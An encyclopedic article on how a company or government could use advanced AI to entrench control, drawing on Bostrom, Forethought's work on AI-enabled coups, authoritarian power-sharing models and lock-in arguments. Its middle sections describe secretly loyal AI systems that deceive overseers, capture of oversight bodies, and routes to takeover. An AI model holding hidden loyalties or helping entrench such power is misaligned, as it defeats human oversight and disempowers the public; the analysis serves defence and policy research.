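# Entrenching Control over Advanced AI before Rivals Can Act

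## What it means to entrench control over AI

An organisation entrenches its control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when it makes that control so secure that rivals, institutions and the public cannot reverse it without unacceptable losses. The organisation might be a company or a government, and the people who benefit might be a handful of executives or officials inside it. Most writing on the subject starts with one actor that has far more capable AI than anyone else for some months or years. That actor uses its lead to ensure that it stays in charge after the others catch up, or that they never do.

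The danger lies in the future. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by a non-profit that gives career advice, starts from a world in which no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Control over AI is entrenched if rivals, the law and the public can no longer reverse it without intolerable harm or expense. The definition needs that limit because almost any arrangement can be reversed by war. A government may have the legal power to regain command of its own administration but perhaps not the practical power, if it would have to switch off the software that pays pensions and runs hospitals. The limit is also imprecise, because a competition authority can bear ten years of litigation that a small rival could not.

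### Leads, seizures, advantages and entrenchment

Arguments about AI and power often slide between four conditions that can occur separately.

A capability lead is the distance between one actor's best AI and a rival's, measured in months or in performance. Frontier developers, the organisations that build models at or near the highest capability of the time, constantly compete for it. A lead in the technology does not determine who controls it. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace observed that all the copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because they could be working for different owners. She added that technologies usually turn out this way.

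Seizing power means taking over an institution, whether by a coup, a hostile takeover or a quiet capture of its offices. People have done this for millennia without AI, and many soon lost what they took. Even those who seize a government leave much outside their control because, as 80,000 Hours notes, no single institution today makes all the important decisions. They may still be far from deciding the future.

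A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition. Grace summarizes Bostrom's standard as an advantage "sufficient for complete world domination". The lead required depends on the strength of the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now.

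Entrenchment concerns how long control lasts and what it would take to undo it. An actor can have either entrenched control or a decisive advantage without the other. An actor able to defeat every rival may choose not to, or may wait until it has lost the advantage. It may also win abroad but become unstable at home; Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) remark in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that a state which "wins" an AI race might not keep its internal stability. Conversely, a company whose systems one country cannot do without could be impossible to dislodge there and still be unable to defeat a foreign army. The two ideas are nearly the same only if domination has to include safety from future attacks as well as present ones, a stricter reading that the EA Forum entry allows for.

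Ordinary market leadership falls well short of entrenched control, even when market shares are very large. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a July 2026 essay by Stead and Hobbs, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of that year. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. But customers of these firms can still switch to something better, competitors can raise money to challenge them, and governments can tax them, regulate them or break them up. TSMC would be hard to replace, since building equivalent factories would take years and a great deal of money, but it is still subject to a state's laws. Market leaders also tend to spread their technology. Paul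 Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, argued that a small group with a new technology will normally sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it.

A market position starts to become entrenchment when the usual remedies stop working. This happens when customers have no alternative, the leader has power over the bodies that would order a remedy, or its lead grows faster than any competitor can invest to catch up.

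### Actors and objects of control

Three kinds of actor could try to entrench control over AI. The first is a frontier developer, or a few people at the top of it. The second is the state, which can combine AI with police, courts and an army, none of which a company has. The third is any other institution with control over something AI depends on or influence over the people who govern AI, such as a chip manufacturer, a cloud provider, an armed service or an international agency. These actors also restrain one another, which complicates any remedy. Stricter government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it might also make it easier for government officials to do so.

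They would need to control deployed AI systems, oversight bodies and compute. Deployed AI systems are those already in use in offices, armies, markets and homes. An oversight body is any board, auditor, regulator, court or legislature with power to inspect or stop an AI developer or user. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models.

Apex AI, a company that 80,000 Hours invented for illustration, acquires a hold on all three. After a research breakthrough in 2029, it secures three of the nine seats on an oversight council that the US government sets up to direct American AI development. It also supplies the systems deployed at the council (security, data analysis and AI advisers), all of which quietly favour Apex. Then it proposes a merger that would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the compute used to train and run AI in the United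 States. The president wants to block the merger, but the council's economic models forecast a collapse if he does, and the attempt to block it fails. The story is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how a hold on one object can protect a hold on another, since the compute deal survives because Apex owns the systems that advise on it.

Apex's advisers have what researchers call a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests while appearing to serve others. A system has a singular loyalty when its designers openly build it to obey one person or small group above law and institutions. Investigators use alignment audits to look for objectives that a model's stated design does not disclose.

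### Acquiring power, disempowering a majority, making it last

Stead and Hobbs give the most explicit definition of the outcome that worries people in this field. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario with three components. First, AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

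The definition requires all three components. A developer with unmatched AI has only acquired power if everyone else's rights and livelihoods remain intact. Today's repressive regimes disempower hundreds of millions of people, but AI isn't the cause, and coups, wars and successions still overturn them. Entrenchment alone is also not enough, since it could happen in a single country or industry while most of the world carried on as before. The definition gives no measure for "severely" or "meaningfully", so two readers could agree on every fact of a case and still classify it differently.

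Stead and Hobbs say the first component can come from unequal access to the best models, unequal access to hardware, or combining AI with some other strength. For example, a government that already has a large security apparatus gains more from surveillance software than its citizens do. A developer could give everyone access to its systems and still capture almost all the economic benefit.

Under the third component they list five mechanisms, each of which removes a way that power has changed hands before. Loyal AI systems could free leaders from needing generals, officials or board members who could turn on them. Automation could remove the leverage ordinary people have had from being able to withhold their labour, purchases and military service. A self-reinforcing lead in AI might prevent foreign or commercial rivals from bringing down weak leaderships, as they have in the past. Values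 built into AI systems could persist after leaders die and societies change their minds. Finally, a society may come to depend on a system until no alternative exists.

The argument depends mostly on the point about human leverage. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that rulers of the modern state have always needed the cooperation of very many people, because soldiers and police enforce the state's will, a bureaucracy runs it, and taxpayers fund it. If machines can fight and administer, and data centres supply the revenue, that need disappears. Ball adds that people could be on the way to disempowerment while elections continue on schedule. This bears directly on the test of reversibility, because a constitutional procedure for removing someone is of little use if the people who would have to carry it out can no longer force compliance.

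It is unclear whether automation will go that far. 80,000 Hours considers the risk among the most pressing in the world, but lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. Abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, existing regulation may redistribute the gains, and voters, the press and civil society will fight to keep their power if they can tell what is happening. People trying to seize power may also distrust their own AI, which could turn on them.

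### The intelligence explosion and the response window

That proviso, "if they can tell what is going on", depends partly on the speed of change. The fear of very fast change comes mainly from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems become able to do AI research as well as human scientists. Their owner can run a great many of them at once, and each improvement they find produces better researchers for the next round, so progress accelerates. A competitor a few months behind may go through the same acceleration a few months later, but by then the leader may have made more progress than it used to make in years. The same delay then means a much wider gap in ability.

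The loop might also be weak, because research needs chips and electricity as well as ideas. The explosion could stall early enough for developers who are behind to catch up. Amadori and colleagues report that those who expect an insurmountable lead usually reply that AI could also ease the shortage by speeding up the design and production of better chips. That reply is a conjecture, and it depends on factories and power supplies as much as on software.

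Stead and Hobbs distinguish leads by how quickly they develop. A lead can build gradually, arise rapidly from an intelligence explosion, or appear instantaneously when somebody hacks the AI systems, gives them particular loyalties, or seizes control of them by policy or force. An instantaneous lead requires no scientific progress.

The danger of any of these depends on the response window, which is the time rivals or institutions need to notice an attempt at entrenchment, decide what to do, and act. Secrecy delays detection, and biased advice can delay the decision. A capability gain counts as sudden here if it arrives faster than they can adjust, so six months could be ample for a company's security team but far too short for a legislature. Elections are slower still, and 80,000 Hours suggests that very fast progress could leave them with little influence.

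Preparation makes it harder for rivals to act. A preparatory investment is a resource, right or position that an actor acquires before the capability arrives and that the capability would make decisive. Long-term electricity contracts, a committee seat or a clause in a procurement agreement may look unremarkable when an actor obtains them, but they matter later because an opponent who has noticed the danger must first undo them.

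Rivals can also take preventive action, which is an attack, sabotage or a restriction meant to stop a competitor before it becomes too strong. A leader may find it hard to dissuade them because everyone knows the leader will soon be strong enough to break any promise of restraint. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### From Bostrom to Strategic Futures

Bostrom's book of July 2014 gave the discussion much of its vocabulary. He asked whether a single AI project might get to dictate the future. In his account, it would do this by gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. His answer depended on how far the leading project was ahead of the next. In the historical cases he considered, the lead was a few months to a few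 years, and a lead of that size would matter more in a faster take-off.

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the power a superintelligence itself would hold. *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford Martin School's notice for his book, compares humanity's position under a superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. According to Grace, Bostrom also thought a superintelligence was more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton.

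Christiano raised an objection in the same year that still has force. He wrote that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a small group with a technical edge will make slower research progress than the rest of the world combined unless its edge is enormous. To keep pace, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage therefore needs to explain why AI is unusual. The explanation offered is an intelligence explosion, and someone who doubts that one will happen has much less reason to fear a sudden takeover by a small team.

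By 2025 attention had widened from the behaviour of AI itself to include the people who control it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, one of the organisations studying this problem, warned in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that a small elite could gain de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. She thought rising inequality and a gradual loss of the public's ability to understand events could be just as dangerous as deliberate power grabs such as AI-enabled military coups. If she is right, watching only for sudden power grabs would miss part of the problem, because an elite could gain control without one.

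Experts disagree about this idea. Amadori and colleagues surveyed expert statements in September 2025 and found three camps. The first expects whoever first has sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. The second agrees about the pace and reach of AI but thinks humans would lose control of it, leaving no human winner to entrench control. The third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, although some in this camp worry about concentrated wealth. Many experts hedge between these views.

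OpenAI set up a team to work on this subject in 2026. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, would lead the new group, called Strategic Futures, and work on the company's frontier policy and internal governance. His launch essay in August, which he presented as his own view and not the company's, described concentration of power as the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. He wants a balance in which no single actor or small set of actors can dominate the rest. He does not want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions is also badly balanced. He also says that no one company should control the economy, and OpenAI is one of the few that could one day do so.

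## Analyses of how control could be made lasting

Most analyses of how control over AI could become permanent begin with the fact that everyone who has held power over a state or a large company has needed other people to exercise it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can deliberately lose paperwork. The analyses begin there because capable enough machines could replace the people who might refuse.

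### Why rulers have had to share power

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators face threats from both the masses they rule and the elites they rule with. His earlier article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models the struggle with the elites. In the model, the dictator uses his position to take power from his allies, who try to deter him by threatening a coup. If he takes enough power, the threat stops being credible. Svolik calls the result an established dictatorship, as opposed to a contested one.

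*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models the bargain between a ruler and his allies. The paper does not discuss AI, but its model is simple enough to apply to it. The ruler holds a share λ of all the power in the country and needs a share κ to stay in office. If λ exceeds κ, he can rule alone. Otherwise he must recruit allies who hold the missing κ − λ and reward them with money, posts or policies. With κ at 50 per cent and λ at 20, he needs allies who hold 30 per cent. If an automated army that only he controls raises λ to 55 per cent, he can rule without allies.

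Power-sharing could break down well before that point. No authority can enforce the ruler's promises, so the allies can punish him only by backing a challenger. Each ally weighs the ruler's payment, b, against the challenger's offer, θ, and the punishment for a failed rebellion, r. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction ρ* of the allies join. Because these talks are secret, each ally has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the offer. An ally who is undecided between loyalty and rebellion considers every level of turnout equally likely, so she puts the chance of failure at ρ*. Loyalty is then worth ρ*b to her and rebellion is worth θ − ρ*r, so she rebels when the offer exceeds ρ*(b + r).

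Invented numbers can illustrate what AI might change. Suppose a ruler pays loyal allies 1 and punishes rebels with a penalty of 1, a rebellion needs half the allies to join, and a challenger offers them 0.8. Paid allies stay loyal because they would need an offer above 1 to rebel. If the ruler stops paying, this threshold falls to 0.5 and they rebel, so he has a reason to keep his word. Now suppose automated surveillance and policing triple the penalty, and a rebellion needs 90% of the allies. The threshold for unpaid allies rises to 2.7, so the ruler can stop paying them without causing a rebellion, even though he still couldn't govern alone.

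Politburos and legislatures help such bargains survive, because allies who meet the ruler regularly can see how much there is to share. But Boix and Svolik predict that rulers will abandon these bodies once the balance of power shifts markedly in their favour. They tested this on data about legislatures in dictatorships, using export concentration and the end of the Cold War as rough proxies for such shifts, and found effects in the predicted directions. The same doubt applies to any board or council meant to restrain the head of an AI project, since its members may be unable to do anything if he ignores them.

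In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues describe a leader's dependence on others by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. They argue that leaders with larger winning coalitions emphasize effective public policy more. On this account, AI could shrink the winning coalition without changing the selectorate, in which case everyone would still have a vote but the leader would no longer have to respect it.

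The evidence for this theory is contested. Its developers tested it on cross-national statistics in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Holcombe's review of the book notes that autocratic leaders stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic ones, despite apparently giving their people less peace and prosperity. But Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the statistical technique introduces omitted variable bias, so the results may attribute to coalition size the effects of something left out of the analysis. Their criticism weakens the claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects, but not the more modest claim that a leader needs some people's support.

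Military force alone is rarely enough to keep control of a country. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the Forethought researcher described a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. They could give orders, but the country would not function without other people's cooperation. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

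### Loyalty and access in deployed systems

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and persuasion. They estimate that if such a system needed about as much computation as a human brain, an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They identify three risk factors (singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access), all of which depend on AI far more capable than any available at the time.

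Forethought worries that armed forces and governments will end up with singularly loyal systems after a series of defensible decisions. It doesn't expect them to buy such systems by default, because people will scrutinise what they buy. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. In another, managers at an AI company reject ethical constraints on an engineering system because the constraints would slow the work. The system will then do anything legal, including things that could later help someone stage a coup.

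Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. An instruction to obey the law would also be incomplete, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires.

Forethought's main remedy is to divide command. Different groups of autonomous weapons could report to different officers, which would preserve the human chain of command. Alternatively, a large group could need the approval of several people to act, and perhaps be subject to a court's veto. Forethought also suggests a hard-coded off-switch under human control. More tentatively, it suggests a rule that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection. These measures would restore some of the old need for cooperation, but they would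 also slow a military down, which commanders who fear imminent war may not accept.

A secretly loyal AI system behaves much like a spy. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI project, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign state. A secretly loyal system matters more than one disloyal employee because a whole AI workforce may derive from a few systems. The people who would normally object also have no reason to until it is too late. In April 2025 Forethought judged that AI deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed. It expects doing so to become easier, but acknowledges that detection will also improve and could keep pace.

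The matching countermeasure is an alignment audit, which researchers have begun to test on models with hidden objectives. Forethought wants auditors from outside the company to have comprehensive access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code and its history. If a company refuses to give outsiders this much access, its own staff could audit with full access while outsiders work with less. Forethought would also split development between teams and have several people review all the code, so that no single person controls the whole process.

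Buying from several suppliers is a further safeguard, because one supplier's systems can monitor another's. This fails if all the suppliers built their products with AI from the same project, so Forethought also wants them to use AI from independent projects. Davidson raised a harder problem on AXRP. If 10 per cent of military systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough for the plotter to succeed. A government with ten honest suppliers and one compromised one is therefore safe only if the honest systems, or the people in charge of them, will actively resist.

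Exclusive access to powerful AI can arise between projects, when one developer pulls ahead, or within a project, when a few people can use capabilities that their colleagues cannot. Neither requires anyone to deploy the AI in a ministry or an army. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and this delay would matter far more during rapid progress. Executives might demand unmonitored use of the best systems for productivity, and a head of state might demand it for national security. Employees now have some protection against this because AI researchers need access to powerful models to do their jobs, but they would lose that protection if AI took over the research.

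To prevent this, Forethought would share access, but not every capability with everyone:

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Cyber operations | First the people who secure critical systems, under monitoring |
| AI research | Employees, auditors and evaluators |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise boards, auditors, all political parties and some foreign governments |

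Wider access helps people check one another but can give more people dangerous tools. Forethought strongly recommends against letting only one actor have a dangerous capability. It proposes sharing such capabilities with trusted outsiders, such as auditors and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and having several parties monitor how the capabilities are used. This looks workable for political strategy, where a rival's adviser can expose a trick, but harder to apply to weapons design, where one malicious user might do great damage before anyone could respond.

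The three risk factors also strengthen one another. If an executive replaces a developer's human staff with AI that is singularly loyal to him, few people remain who could notice or report a secret loyalty in the developer's products. Exclusive access gives him better advice than his opponents have and more technical skill than the auditors have. Secret loyalties could also make his access more exclusive, since the affected systems could help him fully while giving everyone else worse advice. Forethought concludes that the total risk is higher than it would be if the factors were independent, but gives no figure for the difference.

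### Oversight bodies that depend on those they oversee

An oversight body can keep its name, members and legal powers after it has stopped restraining anyone. The oldest way to do this is through appointments. In what Davidson calls an executive coup, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then uses them to change the law. Davidson gave AXRP the example of Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which observers widely considered authoritarian by 2020. People struggle to say on which day the coup took place, which makes it hard to resist, because no single appointment seems serious enough to justify a general strike.

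AI adds a way to take control of an institution without replacing its members. Forethought is especially worried about institutions that check the executive, such as electoral commissions, whose staff can refuse or expose an improper order. A head of state who replaced those staff with loyal AI systems could control a commission while leaving its commissioners in place. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers it has lacked the staff to use, for example by enforcing minor rules only against its opponents.

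Dividing authority is the usual remedy proposed for control of appointments. Forethought recommends independent boards inside AI companies, oversight by legislative committees and courts, and briefings for legislators from every major party. These safeguards depend on different people choosing the overseers. If one party controls the executive, the legislature and the courts, adding another oversight body will achieve little.

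Overseers also rely on the companies they oversee for information. Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to its models to use the best detection methods. When Forethought wrote, developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, so a board or regulator might not know what to ask about. Forethought recommends that developers disclose the capabilities of their internal models, how they allocate computing power, and how well their systems follow the published rules. It also recommends having independent auditors verify those disclosures and protecting employees who reveal what the disclosures leave out.

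This remedy assumes that the auditors can understand what they receive. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, points out that defence against AI increasingly requires AI, because only AI can find software flaws or detect new kinds of fraud fast enough. If one company's systems became far better than all others, the police and the armed forces might have to use that company's AI to protect themselves from it. Outside auditors would then also have to rely on the company's AI, so the company would in effect be assessing itself.

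Keeping several developers at the same level would give overseers an independent source of expertise. But Planned Obsolescence warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe, and that such a balance is hard to engineer. Forethought acknowledges that a single national project might ease the race and improve security, but it would also leave no one outside the project able to check its work.

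Regulation is a less visible route to control, because the company that understands a new technology best often drafts the rules for it. Forethought warns that a frontrunner could lobby for restrictions on its competitors. Even a sound safety requirement can favor the incumbent if only the incumbent can afford to comply. Developers also write model specs, which set out how their AI should behave. These specs will matter more than many statutes if such systems carry out a government's work.

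Someone must also decide what a model spec means when it is unclear. Training AI to follow the drafters' intentions would give the drafters power through intentions nobody else can see. Training it to defer to a committee could let the committee seize power, which today's courts can't do because people would ignore a sufficiently unreasonable ruling. If the AI follows its own reading of the text, somebody may exploit a loophole. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, but recommends publishing the specs and testing them against very many strange cases before much depends on them.

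### Control of compute

The owner of a data centre can decide who uses it, even against a committee's recommendation. Forethought thinks a developer with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute to train even better models. Frontier AI also has some features of a natural monopoly, since a developer spends a lot upfront to build a model and comparatively little to serve each customer.

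Contracts can extend an advantage without transferring ownership. A developer can reserve a manufacturer's output or a power station's electricity for ten years, before any of it has been produced. A rival that later raises just as much money may find nothing to buy. A court or government could cancel the agreement, but it would first have to establish grounds, pay compensation and find another user for the capacity. That delay is enough if the developer needs only a year without competition.

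The owner of a chip design or an AI model can license it on condition that customers do not use it to build a competitor. A state can require a licence to operate large data centres, which lets it stop dangerous projects but also favour its friends. Whether licensing disperses control therefore depends on who grants the licences and whether a refused applicant can appeal to someone else.

Owners of compute can also threaten to withdraw it. Stead and Hobbs warn that an actor in control of indispensable infrastructure could use it to dictate terms and resist governance. The threat is strongest when customers cannot wait for a replacement. A ministry that can manage for two weeks without its AI systems but needs three years to replace them will probably give way. Customers can refuse if they keep a second supplier running, and more of them will pay for one if the owner uses the threat too often.

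Forethought proposes dispersing these powers by encouraging different companies to handle different stages of AI production and supporting compute supply chains in several countries. Inside an AI project, very large computing jobs could require approval from more people. Forethought also warns that sharing a model may achieve little if a few people keep most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. For example, an auditor allowed to use the most capable system for an hour a week can do far less with it than an executive who can run a million copies.

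### Five ways that control becomes hard to reverse

The routes through deployed systems, oversight bodies and compute can all lead to what Stead and Hobbs call structural entrenchment. The table lists a countermeasure for each of their five mechanisms. Forethought proposes most of these countermeasures.

| Mechanism | What has limited power until now | Countermeasure | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
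| Unitary leadership | Generals, officials and directors could desert the leader | Divided command and alignment audits | The leader demands exceptions in a crisis |
| Human redundancy | People could withhold labour, custom or military service | Human staff keep a say, and human soldiers keep domestic duties | Human labour becomes the expensive option |
| Entrenched superiority | Foreign or commercial rivals could bring a leadership down | Several capable developers and shared access | A closer race leaves less time for safety |
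| Values lock-in | Leaders died and societies changed their minds | Public rules that voters can revise | One group controls the revisions |
| Technological dependency | Users could turn to an alternative | Several independent suppliers | The suppliers share an underlying model |

Some of these mechanisms can work without anyone seeking control. A society can become dependent on one supplier through thousands of sensible purchases, and employers can make workers redundant simply to save money. Unitary leadership, however, usually requires someone to want it. Audits and rules against coups target people with bad intentions, so they would do little to prevent a dependency that everyone had chosen.

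Human redundancy makes several of the other routes to lasting control easier. Forethought compares its effect to the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable to their citizens. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI projects would have less financial reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Those citizens would then have less bargaining power when a leader tried to remove his allies or rewrite the rules. The comparison is suggestive, but such a government would still depend on the AI companies it taxed, which could demand concessions in return.

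### How long could it last?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

Finnveden and colleagues begin with why governments have fallen in the past. Foreign powers invade, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders age and die. New technologies favour new values, and insiders rebel or stand aside while others do. They argue that a dominant institution with AGI could escape all of these threats. It would have no foreign rival, its AI systems would not age, no new technology would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow it, and it would not need human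 supporters who might desert.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution cannot answer questions that its drafters never considered, but a stored mind could. Digital copies of that mind in many places would survive local accidents, and error correction would keep them accurate. In the simplest form of error correction, several machines perform each step of a calculation and adopt the majority answer. Protecting a calculation of w operations against errors increases the number of operations to an amount proportional to w log(w), so even very long calculations remain feasible.

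Next, the institution would have to keep the same goals. AI systems might change their values as they learned about the world. For important decisions, the institution could restart an original copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its judgement, or take a vote among many copies with slightly different experiences. If some line of thought kept changing their values, a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid it, even if that halted progress in philosophy. The institution would also have to stop anyone from interfering. With loyal AI systems far outnumbering people, it could carry out enough surveillance to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power.

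The paper expresses confidence about storing information and resisting disruption, but less about giving AI the intended goals and keeping those goals from drifting. It rates it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for trillions of years if it met no alien civilisation, but gives 20 per cent as a safer minimum for that probability. These judgements concern what would be possible, and the longest time spans also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper therefore supports the claim that control could last once someone had it, but offers little reason to think that a company with a six-month lead could get it.

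A less extreme part of their argument, more directly relevant to entrenchment, is that an institution could build stability in stages rather than secure it permanently at the outset. It could devote enough resources to feel safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. Its leaders might do so for ordinary reasons. If AI speeds up technology and politics, they could face a lifetime of upheaval in a year and want protection from it. Several decades would be long enough for rivals to disappear and for the public to lose its bargaining power.

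The paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Bryan Caplan, whom it also cites, considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be right, since a regime may outlast its leader and change its views under the next one. But if Sandberg's estimate is sound, most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, and a dictator would gain more from replacing his unreliable allies than from living forever.

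Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. He called his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied a detailed argument, but no one can test a claim about a million years, and they admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

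### Would a leader simply remove the safeguards?

Forethought thinks its proposed countermeasures would substantially reduce the risk of someone seizing a country, although it accepts that a leader could remove many of them on the way to power. Its reasons vary a good deal in strength.

Leaders do not control all the safeguards that constrain them. A government cannot change the terms on which a company supplies AI unless the company agrees, and an AI company cannot abolish a legislative committee. If a leader tries to cut off information or take away a veto, the people who lose it have a reason to resist, and together they may be strong enough to succeed. Boix and Svolik's point about allies applies here too, in that a safeguard holds for as long as its supporters can punish the leader for breaking it. Contracts, separate suppliers and shared access give supporters that ability, but a promise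 in a company's own policy does not.

Forethought also expects safeguards to last longer if they barely slow researchers down, because an executive who wants to remove them has to find an excuse other than delays. This would help while the executive still needed to persuade colleagues, but hardly at all once the executive had replaced them.

Forethought suggests that many potential usurpers are opportunists, who wouldn't plot for years to take control but might take it if they had exclusive access to powerful AI and nobody was watching. If so, safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined person could get past every one of them. The argument is reasonable, but Forethought has no data on how many leaders are opportunists. Deterring most potential usurpers also wouldn't be enough if one of the others succeeded and then entrenched himself.

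Finally, Forethought argues that because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have good reason to want protection from whoever it turns out to be. That reason weakens once one developer or government is clearly ahead, because its leaders then know the safeguards will restrain them. Forethought wants preparation to begin now so that the measures are in place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup. It also opposes centralising AI development in a single project unless other risks make that necessary. A government that owned the only frontier developer would be both parties to the supply contract, so it could change the terms whenever it liked.

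## Models of sudden capability gains and early preparation

A lead of a few months can be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how fast AI is improving. That speed also determines how much a leader gains by preparing early and how much its opponents lose by waiting.

### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind, and some measure of AI capability doubles every d months. The leader is ahead by L/d doublings, so its capability is 2^(L/d) times its rival's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses one such measure, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length here is the time a skilled person would need for the task, and for the best models it has doubled every four to seven months. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable as its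 rival if the doubling time is four months, and 64 times as capable if it is half a month.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 |
| Half a month | 6 | 64 |

If the doubling time stays the same, a fixed lead in months keeps a developer ahead of its rival by the same multiple in capability. A developer that is 1.7 times ahead today will still be 1.7 times ahead in ten years, however much both developers' systems improve. The multiple grows only if the doubling time shortens.

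The value of a lead also depends on what is doubling. If the measure is the number of AI workers that a developer can run on a given stock of chips, a multiple of 64 means the developer has 64 times as many workers as its rival, all equally able. That would help greatly in searching software for flaws, but hardly at all in a task that one worker already does as well as 64. The formula doesn't measure how much power over an opponent each doubling gives, and an opponent with nuclear weapons may be dangerous even if it falls behind.

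### Growth that is faster than exponential

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens when AI capability doubles at a faster and faster pace. Many models of intelligence explosions use a single equation, in which capability A improves at a rate of k × A^p. When p is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. When p is greater than 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and capability approaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

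When p = 2, capability is inversely proportional to the number of months left before that date, so a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. A developer with 12 months to go is 1.25 times as capable as a rival with 15. If the rival stays exactly three months behind, the ratio rises to 2 nine months later, when they have three and six months to go, and to 7 when the leader has half a month left.

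Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers who use such equations usually think they describe only part of the path, and that something will interrupt the growth. He also shows that capability can grow faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date. If improvement is proportional to A × log(A), for example, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential.

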